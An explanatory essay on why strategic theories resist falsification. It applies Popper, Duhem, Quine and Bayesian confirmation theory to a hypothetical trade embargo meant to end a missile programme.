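# Why strategic theories resist falsification: auxiliary hypotheses and protective reinterpretation

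## What it means to say that a strategy is a theory

A strategy is a plan for using available means to bring about a desired outcome, usually while other people try to prevent it. Anyone who adopts a strategy relies on a belief that these actions will cause that outcome, and the belief can turn out to be wrong. Failure does not settle what the strategist should conclude. If a blockade does not force a surrender, its planners may decide that blockades do not work or that this one let goods through.

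Scientists face the same choice whenever an experiment goes against a theory. Philosophers of science have argued about that choice for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary for discussing failed strategies comes from their work. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. An auxiliary hypothesis is a supporting assumption needed to get a definite prediction from the theory, such as the assumption that the telescope was working. When a prediction fails, the theory or an auxiliary hypothesis may be at fault, and people who want to keep the theory can usually find an auxiliary hypothesis to blame.

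### Strategy as a causal hypothesis

The word "strategy" comes from the Greek for the general's skill, and writers on security still have no agreed definition of it. Biddle (2015), in *Strategy and Grand Strategy*, a US Army War College primer, notes that people now apply the word even to the marketing of drinks. The College has long taught a formula that Colonel Arthur Lykke published in 1989: strategy equals ends (objectives) plus ways (courses of action) plus means (the instruments for reaching the objectives). According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the formula has influenced nearly every strategic document the American military produces.

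The formula lists the parts of a plan without any reason why the courses of action should produce the objectives. Jeffrey Meiser, a political scientist at the University of Portland, attacked it on that ground in 2016. He thought it turned strategy into an exercise in allocating resources, and he proposed to define a strategy as a "theory of success" instead. Meiser (2024), in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness*, takes "theory" to mean a causal explanation and locates most strategic risk there. Strategists believe that action X will cause result Y, and they are mistaken, sometimes with ample resources at hand. (He also reports hearing that "theory of success" has itself become a buzzword among defence planners.)

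Several other writers hold much the same view. Biddle reduces a strategy to the form "if x, then y" and warns that everything linking the means to the end rests on assumptions. Posen (2008), in *A Grand Strategy of Restraint*, defines a grand strategy as a state's theory about how to produce security for itself, including an account of why and how its remedies would work. Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, calls a strategic concept an untested hypothesis and quotes the theorist Colin Gray's statement that "strategies are theories". The idea also appears in business research. Singell (2025), in *Occam's Razor is a Theory*, describes a school which holds that managers experiment and learn better when they specify the causal path from their choices to the firm's performance.

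A second article from the Modern War Institute adds a part that "if x, then y" leaves out, the reason why the action should work. Its example is an American carrier group that sails through the Taiwan Strait after large Chinese air incursions near Taiwan, on the assumption that Beijing will then recognise American resolve. With the circumstances and the reason included, the general form of a strategic theory is this:

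*Doing X in circumstances C will bring about outcome Y through mechanism M.*

In the carrier example, X is the voyage, C is the period after the incursions, M is Beijing's recognition of American resolve, and Y might be a fall in the number of incursions. Containment, the American policy of holding back Soviet expansion during the Cold War, fits the same form, and Hoffman treats it as a clear case of a theory of success. The mechanism was internal decay, which the diplomat George Kennan judged to be already under way in the Soviet system, and the policy's task was to prevent expansion while the decay went on. The American war in Afghanistan had a narrow theory of how to beat the Taliban in the field, but Hoffman sees no sign of a theory of how that victory would produce a stable country.

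Naming the mechanism gives observers more to check. Two officials who agree that an action will work but disagree about why should expect different things to happen along the way.

Not everyone accepts the view of strategy as theory. Hoffman cites historians who credit good strategy to informed intuition and adaptability more than to a worked-out causal plan. He also complains that Meiser, in correcting an obsession with resources, pays too little attention to them. Biddle remarks that leaders in a crisis may grab the first option that looks plausible to quiet domestic critics. A government that does this may not believe its own causal claim, in which case it will learn little if the policy fails. This view therefore fits best where people believe the causal claim and act on it. But even a cynical government usually says publicly that its policy will work, and that claim can be tested whether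 or not the government believes it.

The view is attractive in practice because it helps people hold leaders accountable. Posen argues that a clearly stated grand strategy lets people criticise a policy when leaders propose it and evaluate it afterwards. For example, Meiser reads the Biden administration's plan for leaving Afghanistan as containing the hypothesis that a rapid withdrawal would have no immediate effect on the country's stability. The Afghan government fell in August 2021, before the last American troops had left. But a bad record need not change minds. In the same essay, Posen reviews American interventions from Bosnia to Iraq, judges the results abysmal, and observes that politicians in both parties were openly toying with a war against Iran.

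### Popper on refutation

The standard account of how evidence can count against a theory comes from the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traces it to Vienna in 1919, when his friends were excited about Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis and Alfred Adler's "individual psychology". These theories impressed them because they seemed to explain everything. Popper once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem to him to involve inferiority feelings, the centre of Adler's theory. Adler, who had not seen the child, immediately attributed the case to inferiority feelings and cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that Adler would now presumably add this case to that experience.

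Popper objected that such confirmations were too easy to find. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could think of no human behaviour that did not fit both theories. He came to see this as a weakness, though admirers considered it the theories' great strength.

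Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, so stars seen close to the sun should appear slightly shifted from their usual places. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. Popper held that the theory would have been refuted if the shift had been definitely absent, which is what people would have expected before Einstein. He concluded from this contrast that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that might well have failed. He also held that a good theory rules out certain events, and that the more it rules out, the better it is.

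The logic behind this appears in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which Popper wrote in 1934. To test a theory, one deduces a prediction from it, with the help of other statements one already accepts, and compares the prediction with what happens. If T is the theory and P the prediction, a failure gives an argument that logicians call modus tollens:

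If T, then P.
Not P.
Therefore, not T.

The argument is valid because the third line must be true whenever the first two are. A successful prediction does not prove a theory in the same way. Even if T implies P and P occurs, T may be false, since P may have happened for some other reason. This is Popper's asymmetry between verifying and falsifying. It depends on the theory being a general statement, such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

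A strategy for a particular case usually relies on a general claim of the form "whenever a state does X in circumstances C, Y follows", even though it looks like a claim about that case alone. One clear failure could refute the general claim, provided the state really did X and the circumstances really were C.

Popper proposed falsifiability to separate empirical science from everything else, not to test whether a statement is true or meaningful. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is true and meaningful, but nothing could refute it, so it carries no information about the weather. Popper thought that much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important and might one day become testable. Likewise, a strategic idea that nobody can yet test may be right, but the people who hold it cannot claim that experience supports it.

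### An embargo as a worked example

Suppose that a government wants its neighbour to give up a missile programme. It bans all trade with the neighbour and announces that the programme will end within two years. This example is simpler than any real embargo, but its structure is common. Hoffman's list of causal mechanisms in strategy includes it as "coerce", which means to threaten force, or to deny an actor some resource or benefit, so that it withdraws or settles.

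The core claim of a strategy is the causal claim that its holders are least willing to give up. Here, it is that cutting off a state's trade will make its ruler abandon a weapons programme. The mechanism is that the people the ruler depends on lose income and press the ruler to get the trade back, and the ruler decides that the missiles are not worth the lost trade.

Nothing about this neighbour and these two years follows from the core claim alone. To get a definite prediction the government also needs at least four auxiliary hypotheses:

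1. The embargo is enforced: customs officers stop the goods, and smuggling stays small.
2. No other state fills the gap by buying what the neighbour used to sell or selling what it used to buy.
3. The loss reaches the ruling group, and does not fall only on people whom the ruler can ignore.
4. The ruler can change course and survive, so that giving up the missiles does not mean losing power.

Enforcement belongs to X, since an embargo that exists only on paper is not the action the theory is about. The absence of substitutes, the exposure of the ruling group and the ruler's freedom to retreat belong to the circumstances C. Biddle's advice to anyone seeking a concession from a rival includes some of the same conditions. She says they should at least assess what is at stake for each side, how much hardship each population will bear, how the rival's society and government hold together, and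 whether their own instruments suit the purpose. She does not list other states separately, though the embargo depends heavily on them.

Together, the core claim and the four assumptions imply a dated prediction. If the embargo begins on 1 January, the neighbour will have stopped building and testing missiles by 31 December of the following year. The prediction does not follow without all four assumptions. If a third state buys the neighbour's ore at the old price, for instance, the ruling group loses no income and has no reason to press anyone.

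This theory meets Popper's standard because it is easy to describe what would count against it, such as a missile launch in the third year. Success would be harder to interpret. The programme might end because its chief engineer defected, or because the neighbour ran short of money for reasons unrelated to trade, and the embargo's supporters would be tempted to credit the embargo.

An embargo also differs from an eclipse because its target can respond to the prediction. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that sets Oedipus's story in motion. A ruler who hears that the embargo's planners expect results within two years has a reason to stockpile fuel and hold out for three.

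### Three ways to resist refutation

Strategies can escape the verdict of events in quite different ways, and the word "unfalsifiable" tends to run them together.

Some claims are too vague to predict anything. Suppose the government had announced only that the embargo would "put pressure on" the neighbour's leadership and shape its choices over time. It could then say that the pressure is working if the neighbour slows its missile programme, and that the leadership is lashing out under pressure if the neighbour speeds it up. Popper observed that astrologers made their prophecies so vague that they could hardly fail. Strategists can do the same without meaning to deceive. Biddle allows that a strategist may claim only that using resource X will "at least move in the direction of" the objective. This is realistic advice, but the claim can survive almost any result unless someone also specifies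 how far and by when. Hoffman goes further and dismisses most so-called strategies as lofty objectives and wish lists, with no causal claim to test.

Other failures to learn come from the people who hold the theory. A minister can make a precise prediction, see it proved wrong when the missile flies in the third year, and carry on as though nothing had happened. Popper conceded that a person can refuse to acknowledge any falsifying experience without contradicting himself. Biddle thinks milder versions of this are common, since people under stress see what they want to see and filter out evidence that is uncomfortable for them or their institution. Rewording the theory will not fix this, because the claim was testable and was tested, but the person responsible would not accept the result.

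The subject here is a third situation, in which the claim is definite and its holders accept that the prediction failed, but can still blame something other than the core claim. When the missile flies, the embargo's defenders say that smugglers carried oil across the mountains, that another state bought the ore, that the ruler's circle was living on its savings, or that the ruler would have lost power had he given way. Any of these explanations may be true in a given case. If smugglers did replace half of the lost trade, the launch is weak evidence about what a tight embargo would have done.

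Defenders of a theory can give the same replies when the replies are false. Popper wrote that admirers of a refuted theory can always save it by adding an ad hoc assumption, one made only for that purpose, or by reinterpreting the theory. He accused Marx's followers of this. On Popper's account, some of Marx's early predictions were testable and failed, and Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. The embargo's defenders could do the same by deciding, after the launch, that "ending" the programme had only ever meant slowing it. Protective reinterpretation means re-describing an assumption, a test or an outcome after a failure so that the core claim survives. Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher of science, called the claim that people shield in this way the "hard core" and the assumptions they adjust around it the "protective belt".

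Popper admitted that logic cannot forbid these evasions, so he proposed to define the empirical method as one that excludes them. He also wanted people to agree in advance which observations would refute a theory. Such rules can bind scientists who have chosen to follow them, but a foreign ministry has made no such choice. A flat ban on blaming assumptions would also be a bad rule for a ministry, because assumptions sometimes fail while the core claim is sound.

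Better drafting does not remove the difficulty either. The embargo came with a date and an observable outcome, and its defenders may be honest. When the missile is launched, modus tollens shows only that the core claim and the four assumptions are not all true, and the launch alone does not show which of these five statements are false. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine identified this limit on refutation. Thornton (2007), in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis*, argues that consistency should have pushed Popper himself towards Quine's position.

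## Why a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong

The embargo is easier to analyse with letters for its parts. H is the core claim, O is the predicted end of the missile programme within two years, and A1 to A4 are the auxiliary hypotheses about enforcement, other states, the ruling group's losses and the ruler's freedom to retreat. When the neighbour launches a missile in the third year, the argument runs:

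Suppose a strategic hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A1, A2, A3 and A4 together imply an observation O. If O does not occur, at least one of the five is false, but the failed prediction does not show which.

A critic who wants to conclude that H is false needs another premise, that A1 to A4 are all true, and the launch cannot supply it. Five statements that can each be true or false have 32 possible combinations. The launch rules out only one of these, the combination in which all five are true, and H is true in 15 of the 31 that remain. (These are counts and not probabilities, since some of the combinations may be far-fetched.)

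Even the judgment that O did not occur depends on an assumption. If the neighbour says it launched a weather satellite, the planners need to know something about rocket design before they can say it tested a missile.

Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and psychologists have also taken it up. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, describes it as a problem of assigning credit or blame to central and auxiliary hypotheses, and thinks probability theory can divide the blame between them by degrees.

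### Duhem on physics

In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a selection from a book first published in 1906, Duhem made the argument specifically about physics. A physiologist can set theory aside, cut the front root of a spinal nerve, and see whether part of the body stops moving. A physicist cannot, because adjusting an instrument and interpreting its reading both require theory.

One of Duhem's examples concerns polarised light, in which the vibrations keep to a single direction. F. E. Neumann had assumed that they run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, two light beams arranged in a certain way should produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem pointed out that Wiener had also made other assumptions, including that the average kinetic energy of the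 vibration measures the intensity of the light, and that the change in a photographic coating records that intensity. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with the result if one measures intensity by average potential energy instead.

Duhem also discussed a more famous test, of Newton's theory that light consists of fast projectiles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, believed that the result would decide whether light consists of projectiles or waves. Duhem argued that it showed only that something in Newton's system of optics was wrong, and that the error might lie in the assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles.

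Even a refutation of the projectile theory of light would not have proved that light is a wave in a medium, though Arago thought it would. Physicists can never be sure that they have thought of every possibility, and James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could equally well be an electrical disturbance. The same mistake is easy to make about policy. Suppose one official wanted the embargo and another wanted to threaten an invasion. Even if the launch refuted the case for embargoes, it would not be evidence that a threat would have worked.

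Logic does not settle which assumption to give up, so Duhem left the choice to what he called "good sense". He imagined a cautious physicist who keeps the main theory and adds corrections, and a bold one who replaces the theory. Neither is illogical, though people may reasonably think that the bold one was too hasty or that the cautious one is holding on to a failed theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years by adding corrections, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense.

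Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a long quarrel claim to have it. He also thought that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own systems and too severe towards other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* doubts that good sense helps much. It gives the example of astronomers who correctly blamed an unseen planet for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, then wrongly made the same guess about Mercury.

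### Quine on the whole of science

The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended this point about physics to all knowledge. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he wrote that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He pictured all our beliefs, from geography to logic, as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, we have to change something in it, but we can largely choose what.

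Quine's example of a statement near the edge of our system of beliefs is that there are brick houses on Elm Street. Someone who walks down the street and sees only wooden houses would normally drop the statement, but could keep it by pleading hallucination or even by changing the laws of logic. "Any statement can be held true come what may", Quine wrote, if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere. He did not recommend such changes. He thought that people naturally prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible, so someone who sees no brick houses on Elm Street revises a belief about houses and leaves logic alone.

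Writers often treat Duhem and Quine as authors of a single thesis, and Roger Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, objects to this. He splits the usual "Duhem–Quine thesis" into two claims:

1. Because empirical statements are connected, evidence cannot refute any one of them on its own.
2. If we want to keep a particular statement, we can always do so by adjusting another.

Ariew reads Duhem as accepting at most the claim about refutation, not the claim that a theory can always be rescued. Duhem's cautious physicist might try to save the theory and fail. Duhem also confined his argument to theoretical physics, and Ariew thinks he would have modified it if evidence about how physicists work had contradicted it. Quine's thesis covers all statements and all evidence, so it is harder to say what evidence could count against it.

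Ariew's reading seems right to me, with one qualification. Duhem did write that physicists would "undoubtedly" have reconciled the hypothesis that light consists of projectiles with Foucault's result if they had cared to try. But he was speaking about that one hypothesis, and he gave no general argument that every hypothesis could be saved.

### Whether any claim can be saved

If every claim could be saved, people would learn from a failed strategy only if they chose to. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*, denied that logic guarantees a claim can always be saved. Suppose that hypothesis H and assumptions A led to a prediction, and that people observed something else. To save H, its defenders need a nontrivial new set of assumptions that, together with H, implies the actual observation. Grünbaum argued that logic does not ensure that such a set exists, so someone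 has to find it in each case. He also claimed that some hypotheses cannot be saved this way, and offered the testing of physical geometry as a counterexample.

Grünbaum aimed this argument at Duhem. Ariew thinks it does not apply to Duhem's view but may well succeed against the stronger claim in Quine's essay. Quine conceded in a letter to Grünbaum that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial".

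Larry Laudan argued in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that if "saving" a claim means only making it logically compatible with the evidence, anyone can save any claim by deleting an assumption without replacing it. The embargo's planners could drop A2, the assumption that no other state fills the gap. H would no longer conflict with the launch, because without A2 it would imply nothing about when the missiles stop. But the planners would also lose whatever A2 had helped them explain, such as the success of some earlier embargo, and H would have less support than before.

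Saving a claim might instead mean finding a new assumption that, together with the claim, implies the actual result. The planners could propose that a third state bought the ore at the old price, but someone could check shipping records and find that nobody bought it. Laudan agrees with Grünbaum that nobody has proved that a suitable new assumption always exists.

Finally, saving a claim might mean showing that it is still rational to hold it. For Laudan, this requires reasons at least as strong as those for any known rival. One rival to H is the claim that rulers seldom trade weapons for commerce. Laudan finds no argument in Quine's essay that every claim could meet this standard, and he thinks that if every claim could, the flat-earth hypothesis would be as sound as its competitors.

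The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that the rules people use to decide what is rational are also part of the fabric of belief, so people could revise them too, and Laudan cannot take them for granted. This is a serious reply in the theory of knowledge, but I doubt it matters much to a ministry, where the supporters and critics of an embargo normally accept the same rules about dates and shipping records.

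Duhem's narrower point still holds. Laudan grants, for the sake of argument, that single theories make no testable predictions alone, and he begins his essay with Duhem's remark that pure logic is not the only rule for our judgments. The launch therefore leaves open where the error lies, but that does not mean every excuse deserves belief. If a minister blames smugglers, other people can ask for evidence of smuggling.

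### Why strategies are harder to test than physical theories

Duhem and Quine wrote about science, where investigators have several advantages that strategists usually lack.

Physicists can often test an auxiliary hypothesis in a separate experiment. Someone who distrusted Wiener's photographic plates could expose them to lamps of different brightness, with no polarised light involved. That test would need its own assumptions, but it would not depend on Neumann's. The embargo's planners can do much the same for A1 and A2 by inspecting ports and reading other states' trade figures. They have no comparable test of A4, because they can find out whether the ruler could give up the missiles and keep power only if he gives them up. Until then they must rely on the opinions of intelligence analysts, who may disagree.

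The prediction also assumes that the government carries out the strategy properly. Suppose the government exempted spare parts from the embargo to please an exporter. After the launch, supporters can say that nobody tried a real embargo. Physicists also blame badly run experiments, but another laboratory can build Foucault's apparatus and repeat the measurement, whereas no second government is likely to repeat the embargo more carefully. The excuse is easiest to make when nobody said beforehand how much counts as doing X, since a government could always have stopped more ships. It is much weaker when the action is simple, as in the earlier example of a carrier group sailing through the Taiwan Strait, where it is clear whether the ships made the voyage.

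In strategy, unlike in Foucault's experiment on light, an opponent can make an assumption false after the planners have checked it. Suppose that no third state wanted the neighbour's ore before the embargo. After losing its usual customers, the neighbour cuts the price, and a state that had never shown any interest begins to buy. The embargo's supporters can truthfully say that A2 failed.

But this excuse is weaker than it looks, because the embargo itself attracted the buyer. If embargoes regularly attract new buyers, the failure of A2 is a normal effect of embargoes, and a government deciding on the next one should count it against the policy. Supporters would have a better excuse if the buyer had come for an unrelated reason, such as a distant war that doubled demand for ore.

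Strategic claims also tend to hold only "other things being equal", as physical laws can. Duhem discusses the law that a freely falling body accelerates at a constant rate. If a measured fall departs slightly from the law, physicists say that the body was not falling freely and look for an obstacle such as air resistance. Édouard Le Roy concluded that no experiment could contradict the law, because the law defines what "falling freely" means. Duhem instead thought that physicists keep the law because corrections like the one for air resistance have worked so often. If such corrections stopped working, physicists might give up the law, as they had given up the principle that light always travels in straight lines.

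Physicists know that air resistance matters and can estimate its size, but there is no agreed list of the conditions that must hold for an embargo to work. After the launch, its supporters may mention a good harvest, a rise in oil prices, or an election at home that made the ruler think the embargo would soon end. Any of these may have mattered, but if nobody named them in advance, critics cannot tell how many more there are. Supporters can also start calling an embargo "effective" only if the other side gives in. "Effective embargoes work" is then true by definition, as Le Roy thought the law of falling bodies was, but it lacks the record of successful corrections that gave Duhem a reason to trust the law.

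There are also very few trials. Four assumptions that can each hold or fail have 16 combinations, and an experimenter would want to observe many of them. A government may try only one or two embargoes against missile programmes in a generation. Scholars can add cases from other countries and decades, but they then have to assume that the cases are alike, and if the results disagree, that assumption may be the one that is wrong. Parts of a strategy can be tested much more often than the whole. Customs officers search ships every day, so a ministry can find out within months whether its searches stop smuggling, though it may never see enough embargoes to find out whether they end missile programmes.

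Each of these difficulties also occurs in other fields. Astronomers cannot rerun the solar system, and biologists who test what a gene does have to assume a lot about other genes. But strategists tend to face all the difficulties at once, and physics has no counterpart to opponents who react on purpose.

### When the blame can be placed

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must work out the cause of an illness from its effects on the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. The philosopher Noretta Koertge preferred a mechanical comparison from the novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, in which, when the ignition fails, one tests the spark plugs before dismantling the carburettor. Ariew answers that her comparison assumes one can separate the parts, which Duhem denied about physics. An embargo falls somewhere between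 the body and the machine, because observers can examine only some of its parts separately.

They can learn from the launch only that if A1 to A4 were true, then H is false. *Background Theories and Total Science*, a paper on the Duhem–Quine thesis, gives a similar example of an experiment which shows that if light travels in a straight line, then the Earth is round. How useful the result of the launch is depends on what people can find out about the four assumptions by other means.

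Suppose that satellite photographs and port records show that the neighbour's trade fell by 95 per cent and stayed there, and that bank records show heavy losses among the ruler's closest supporters. A1, A2 and A3 then look secure, which leaves only H and A4 in doubt and reduces the 31 combinations to three: only H is false, only A4 is false, or both are. Further evidence might settle A4 as well. If the army and the ruling party had privately urged the ruler to accept a deal, it would be hard to maintain that a deal would have cost him his position, and H would probably be the false assumption.

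The evidence can also show that the failed prediction does not count against the core claim, as it would if inspectors found that smugglers had replaced half of the lost trade. Critics would then be wrong to cite the launch as proof that embargoes fail.

Each of these checks depends on assumptions, as Duhem would have insisted. Someone may have misread a photograph or forged a bank record. But the assumptions behind a photograph of an empty harbour are about cameras and ships, and people can agree on them even if they disagree about embargoes.

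## How probability divides the blame between a strategy and its assumptions

Port records and photographs of harbours can settle some disputes about a failed embargo, but planners often have to decide what to believe before such evidence arrives. They usually trust some of their assumptions more than others, and Bayesian philosophers of science use that difference to divide the blame. These philosophers represent a person's confidence in a belief as a probability between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then gives the confidence the person should have after seeing new evidence.

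The philosopher Jon Dorling applied this method to Duhem's problem in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach adopted it in a textbook section headed "The Duhem Problem Solved by Bayesian Means". In 2001 Michael Strevens proposed a simpler formula that needs only two numbers and is the easiest to start with when assessing a strategy.

### What one failure does to the core claim

Here h stands for the core claim that cutting off a state's trade will make its ruler abandon a weapons programme, and a stands for the statement that all four auxiliary hypotheses are true. Suppose that before the embargo the planners put the probability of h at 0.7. They also think that if h is true, there is a 0.6 chance that all four auxiliaries hold in this case, written P(a|h) = 0.6. They need not be very pessimistic to choose 0.6, since four independent assumptions that are each 88 per cent likely to be true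 have only about a 60 per cent chance of all being true.

Imagine 100 equally likely situations that fit everything the planners know on the day the embargo begins. The core claim is true in 70 of them. The auxiliaries also hold in 42 of those 70, and there the missile programme ends on time. In the other 28 the core claim is true but an auxiliary fails, and in the remaining 30 the core claim is false. If the programme continues in all 58 of these cases, the neighbour's missile launch rules out only the 42 successes. The core claim is true in 28 of the remaining 58 situations, so the planners' confidence in it should fall from 0.7 to 28/58, or about 0.48.

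The same steps work for any numbers:

1. Before the test, the probability that h and a are both true is P(h)P(a|h). The failure rules this combination out.
2. Everything else has probability 1 − P(h)P(a|h).
3. Within what is left, h is true with a false auxiliary, which has probability P(h)(1 − P(a|h)).
4. Dividing the third quantity by the second gives the new probability of h.

So Strevens's formula is:

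P(h|failure) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(h)P(a|h))

Odds make the formula easier to use. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. A failure multiplies the odds on h by 1 − P(a|h). Here that factor is 0.4, which reduces the odds from 2.33 to 0.93, a probability of 0.48. The more the planners trusted their auxiliaries, the more a failure lowers the probability of the core claim. If they had put P(a|h) at 0.95, that probability would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.10, and at 0.1 it would have fallen only to 0.68.

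A failure also gives little support to any particular excuse. Suppose each auxiliary has an independent 12 per cent chance of being false. After the launch, the probability that enforcement failed rises from 0.12 to 0.21, while the probability that the core claim is false rises from 0.30 to 0.52. A minister who blames smugglers for the embargo's failure, with only the launch as evidence, is probably wrong.

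Evidence about the auxiliaries can quickly change the figure of 0.48. If the auxiliaries are independent of the core claim, that figure is the weighted average of two possible outcomes. If inspectors find that an auxiliary was false, confidence in the core claim returns to 0.7, because the failure of an unenforced embargo is not evidence about enforced ones. If they confirm all four auxiliaries, confidence falls to zero. Given the launch, the first outcome has a probability of about 69 per cent and the second about 31 per cent.

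### Further failures and other observers

Suppose the government tries embargoes against other states and those fail too. If each new case independently has a 0.6 chance of satisfying the auxiliaries, every failure multiplies the odds on the core claim by 0.4 again. Confidence in that claim falls from 0.48 to 0.27 after a second failure and to 0.13 after a third.

If the same faulty auxiliary persists from one attempt to the next, later failures add no evidence against the core claim. Suppose the government renews the embargo for another two years, but a long mountain border makes enforcement impossible. The programme would continue if the core claim were false, or if it were true and the border still leaked, so the second failure does not help to tell the two apart. Confidence in the core claim stays at 0.48 for as long as the border leaks. An official who counts three failures and a colleague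 who counts one failure repeated three times may agree on every fact about the launches and disagree only about the border.

A government can learn more from its next attempt if it first fixes the fault it blames. If closing the border and checking the other assumptions raises P(a|h) to 0.9 for the second embargo, another failure lowers the probability of the core claim from 0.48 to 0.09.

People who start with different opinions can still disagree after the same failure without either making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose a believer puts the core claim at 0.9, a doubter puts it at 0.3, and both put P(a|h) at 0.6. After the launch, each should multiply the odds on the claim by 0.4, which brings the believer to 0.78 and the doubter to 0.15. The believer can still think that embargoes probably work without having ignored the evidence.

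With fresh auxiliary assumptions in each case, the believer's confidence would drop below 0.5 after three failures. A laboratory can produce three failures quickly, but in foreign policy they can take a long time to accumulate because such embargoes are rare. Someone who still believes in the strategy at the end of a career may therefore have done nothing wrong, as long as their confidence has fallen.

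### Holding people to their own forecasts

The formula becomes more useful when people have said in advance how likely the strategy was to work. If success requires both the core claim and the auxiliaries, the probability of success is P(h)P(a|h). Putting P(success) in place of that product gives:

P(h|failure) = (P(h) − P(success)) / (1 − P(success))

This version does not require a separate estimate for the auxiliaries. Someone who gave the core claim a probability of 0.9 and success a probability of 0.8 must, after a failure, lower the probability of the core claim to (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), which is 0.5. That person cannot then say that the auxiliaries were always doubtful, because the original numbers imply a P(a|h) of 0.89, meaning they thought the auxiliaries were very likely to hold if the core claim was true.

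The table shows what other forecasts would have committed the same person to, always starting with the core claim at 0.9.

| Stated chance of success | Implied P(a\|h) | Core claim after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

A strategist who forecast a low chance of success can still believe strongly in the core claim after a failure. But governments seldom ask the public to bear the cost of an embargo that they expect to fail four times out of five. Confidence helps win support for a policy, but it also makes the policy's failure stronger evidence against the theory behind it.

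The check allows excuses that come with evidence. If customs records found after the launch show that half the trade continued, the person who fell to 0.5 may go back to near 0.9. The check does not allow that increase without the records.

It also needs an adjustment when the programme might end for an unrelated reason, such as the defection of its chief engineer. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance of this if the embargo itself was going to fail. Part of the forecast of 0.8 then came from luck, and the person who put the core claim at 0.9 should lower that to 0.55 instead of 0.5. A strategist can fairly make this adjustment, but it is small unless luck made up a large part of the forecast.

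We can't divide the blame this way unless someone wrote down the probabilities beforehand, and officials rarely do. An official who called success "likely" can later claim to have meant 0.55. An official may also have given the public a higher probability than he believed, in which case the failure is better evidence about his candour than about his theory.

### Why astronomers could keep Newton

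Dorling's own example had a very different result from the embargo. Astronomers had observed that the moon was gradually speeding up in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the observed rate, and scientists took this as a triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction disagreed with the observations. Scientists treated the disagreement as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and dropped an auxiliary hypothesis, the assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too weak to change the Earth's rotation noticeably.

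Dorling showed that this need not be favouritism. He guessed that a typical scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. By his calculation, the failed prediction should have lowered the theory only to 0.897 but the auxiliary to 0.003. In the abstract of the 1979 paper, reproduced on PhilArchive, he wrote that a failed prediction can leave scientists almost as sure of their hard core as they were before.

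Strevens's formula would lower the confidence of a believer with those starting numbers to 0.78, and the difference comes from the theory's rivals. Dorling (1982) explained in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that most serious alternatives to Newton's theory could not account for the moon's acceleration either. He estimated that the rivals that could explain an effect of roughly the right size deserved about one fiftieth of the belief scientists gave to all the rivals combined. Abandoning Newton's theory would therefore hardly have helped explain the observation, whereas tidal friction would explain it whichever theory was true.

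By Dorling's result, a failed prediction divides the odds on the theory by 1 + s × (the odds on the auxiliary). Here s is the share of the rivals, weighted by how much people believe them, that would explain the observation without giving up the auxiliary. In the moon's case, the odds on Newton were 9, the odds on the auxiliary were 1.5 and s was 1/50, so scientists should have divided 9 by 1.03, which gives about 8.7. If every rival would have led people to expect the failure, s is 1 and they divide 9 by 2.5. That gives odds of 3.6, or a probability of 0.78, the same figure that Strevens's formula gives.

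For an embargo, s is close to 1 because the main rival view, that rulers seldom trade weapons for commerce, predicts the missile launch. Dorling drew the same contrast between the hard sciences and the social sciences. He thought that in the social sciences it is usually easy to find a plausible alternative theory that predicts exactly the result that counted against the original one, so it is usually irrational there to protect a theory as the astronomers protected Newton's.

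His example was Marx, who predicted that workers' living standards under capitalism would decline over the long run. They rose, as most rival theories had predicted. By the same consistency check, Marx could not blame his auxiliaries, because he needed them to be almost certain in order to predict the revolution. If a Marxist had given the theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliaries 0.95, the rise in living standards should have reduced the theory's probability to 0.31.

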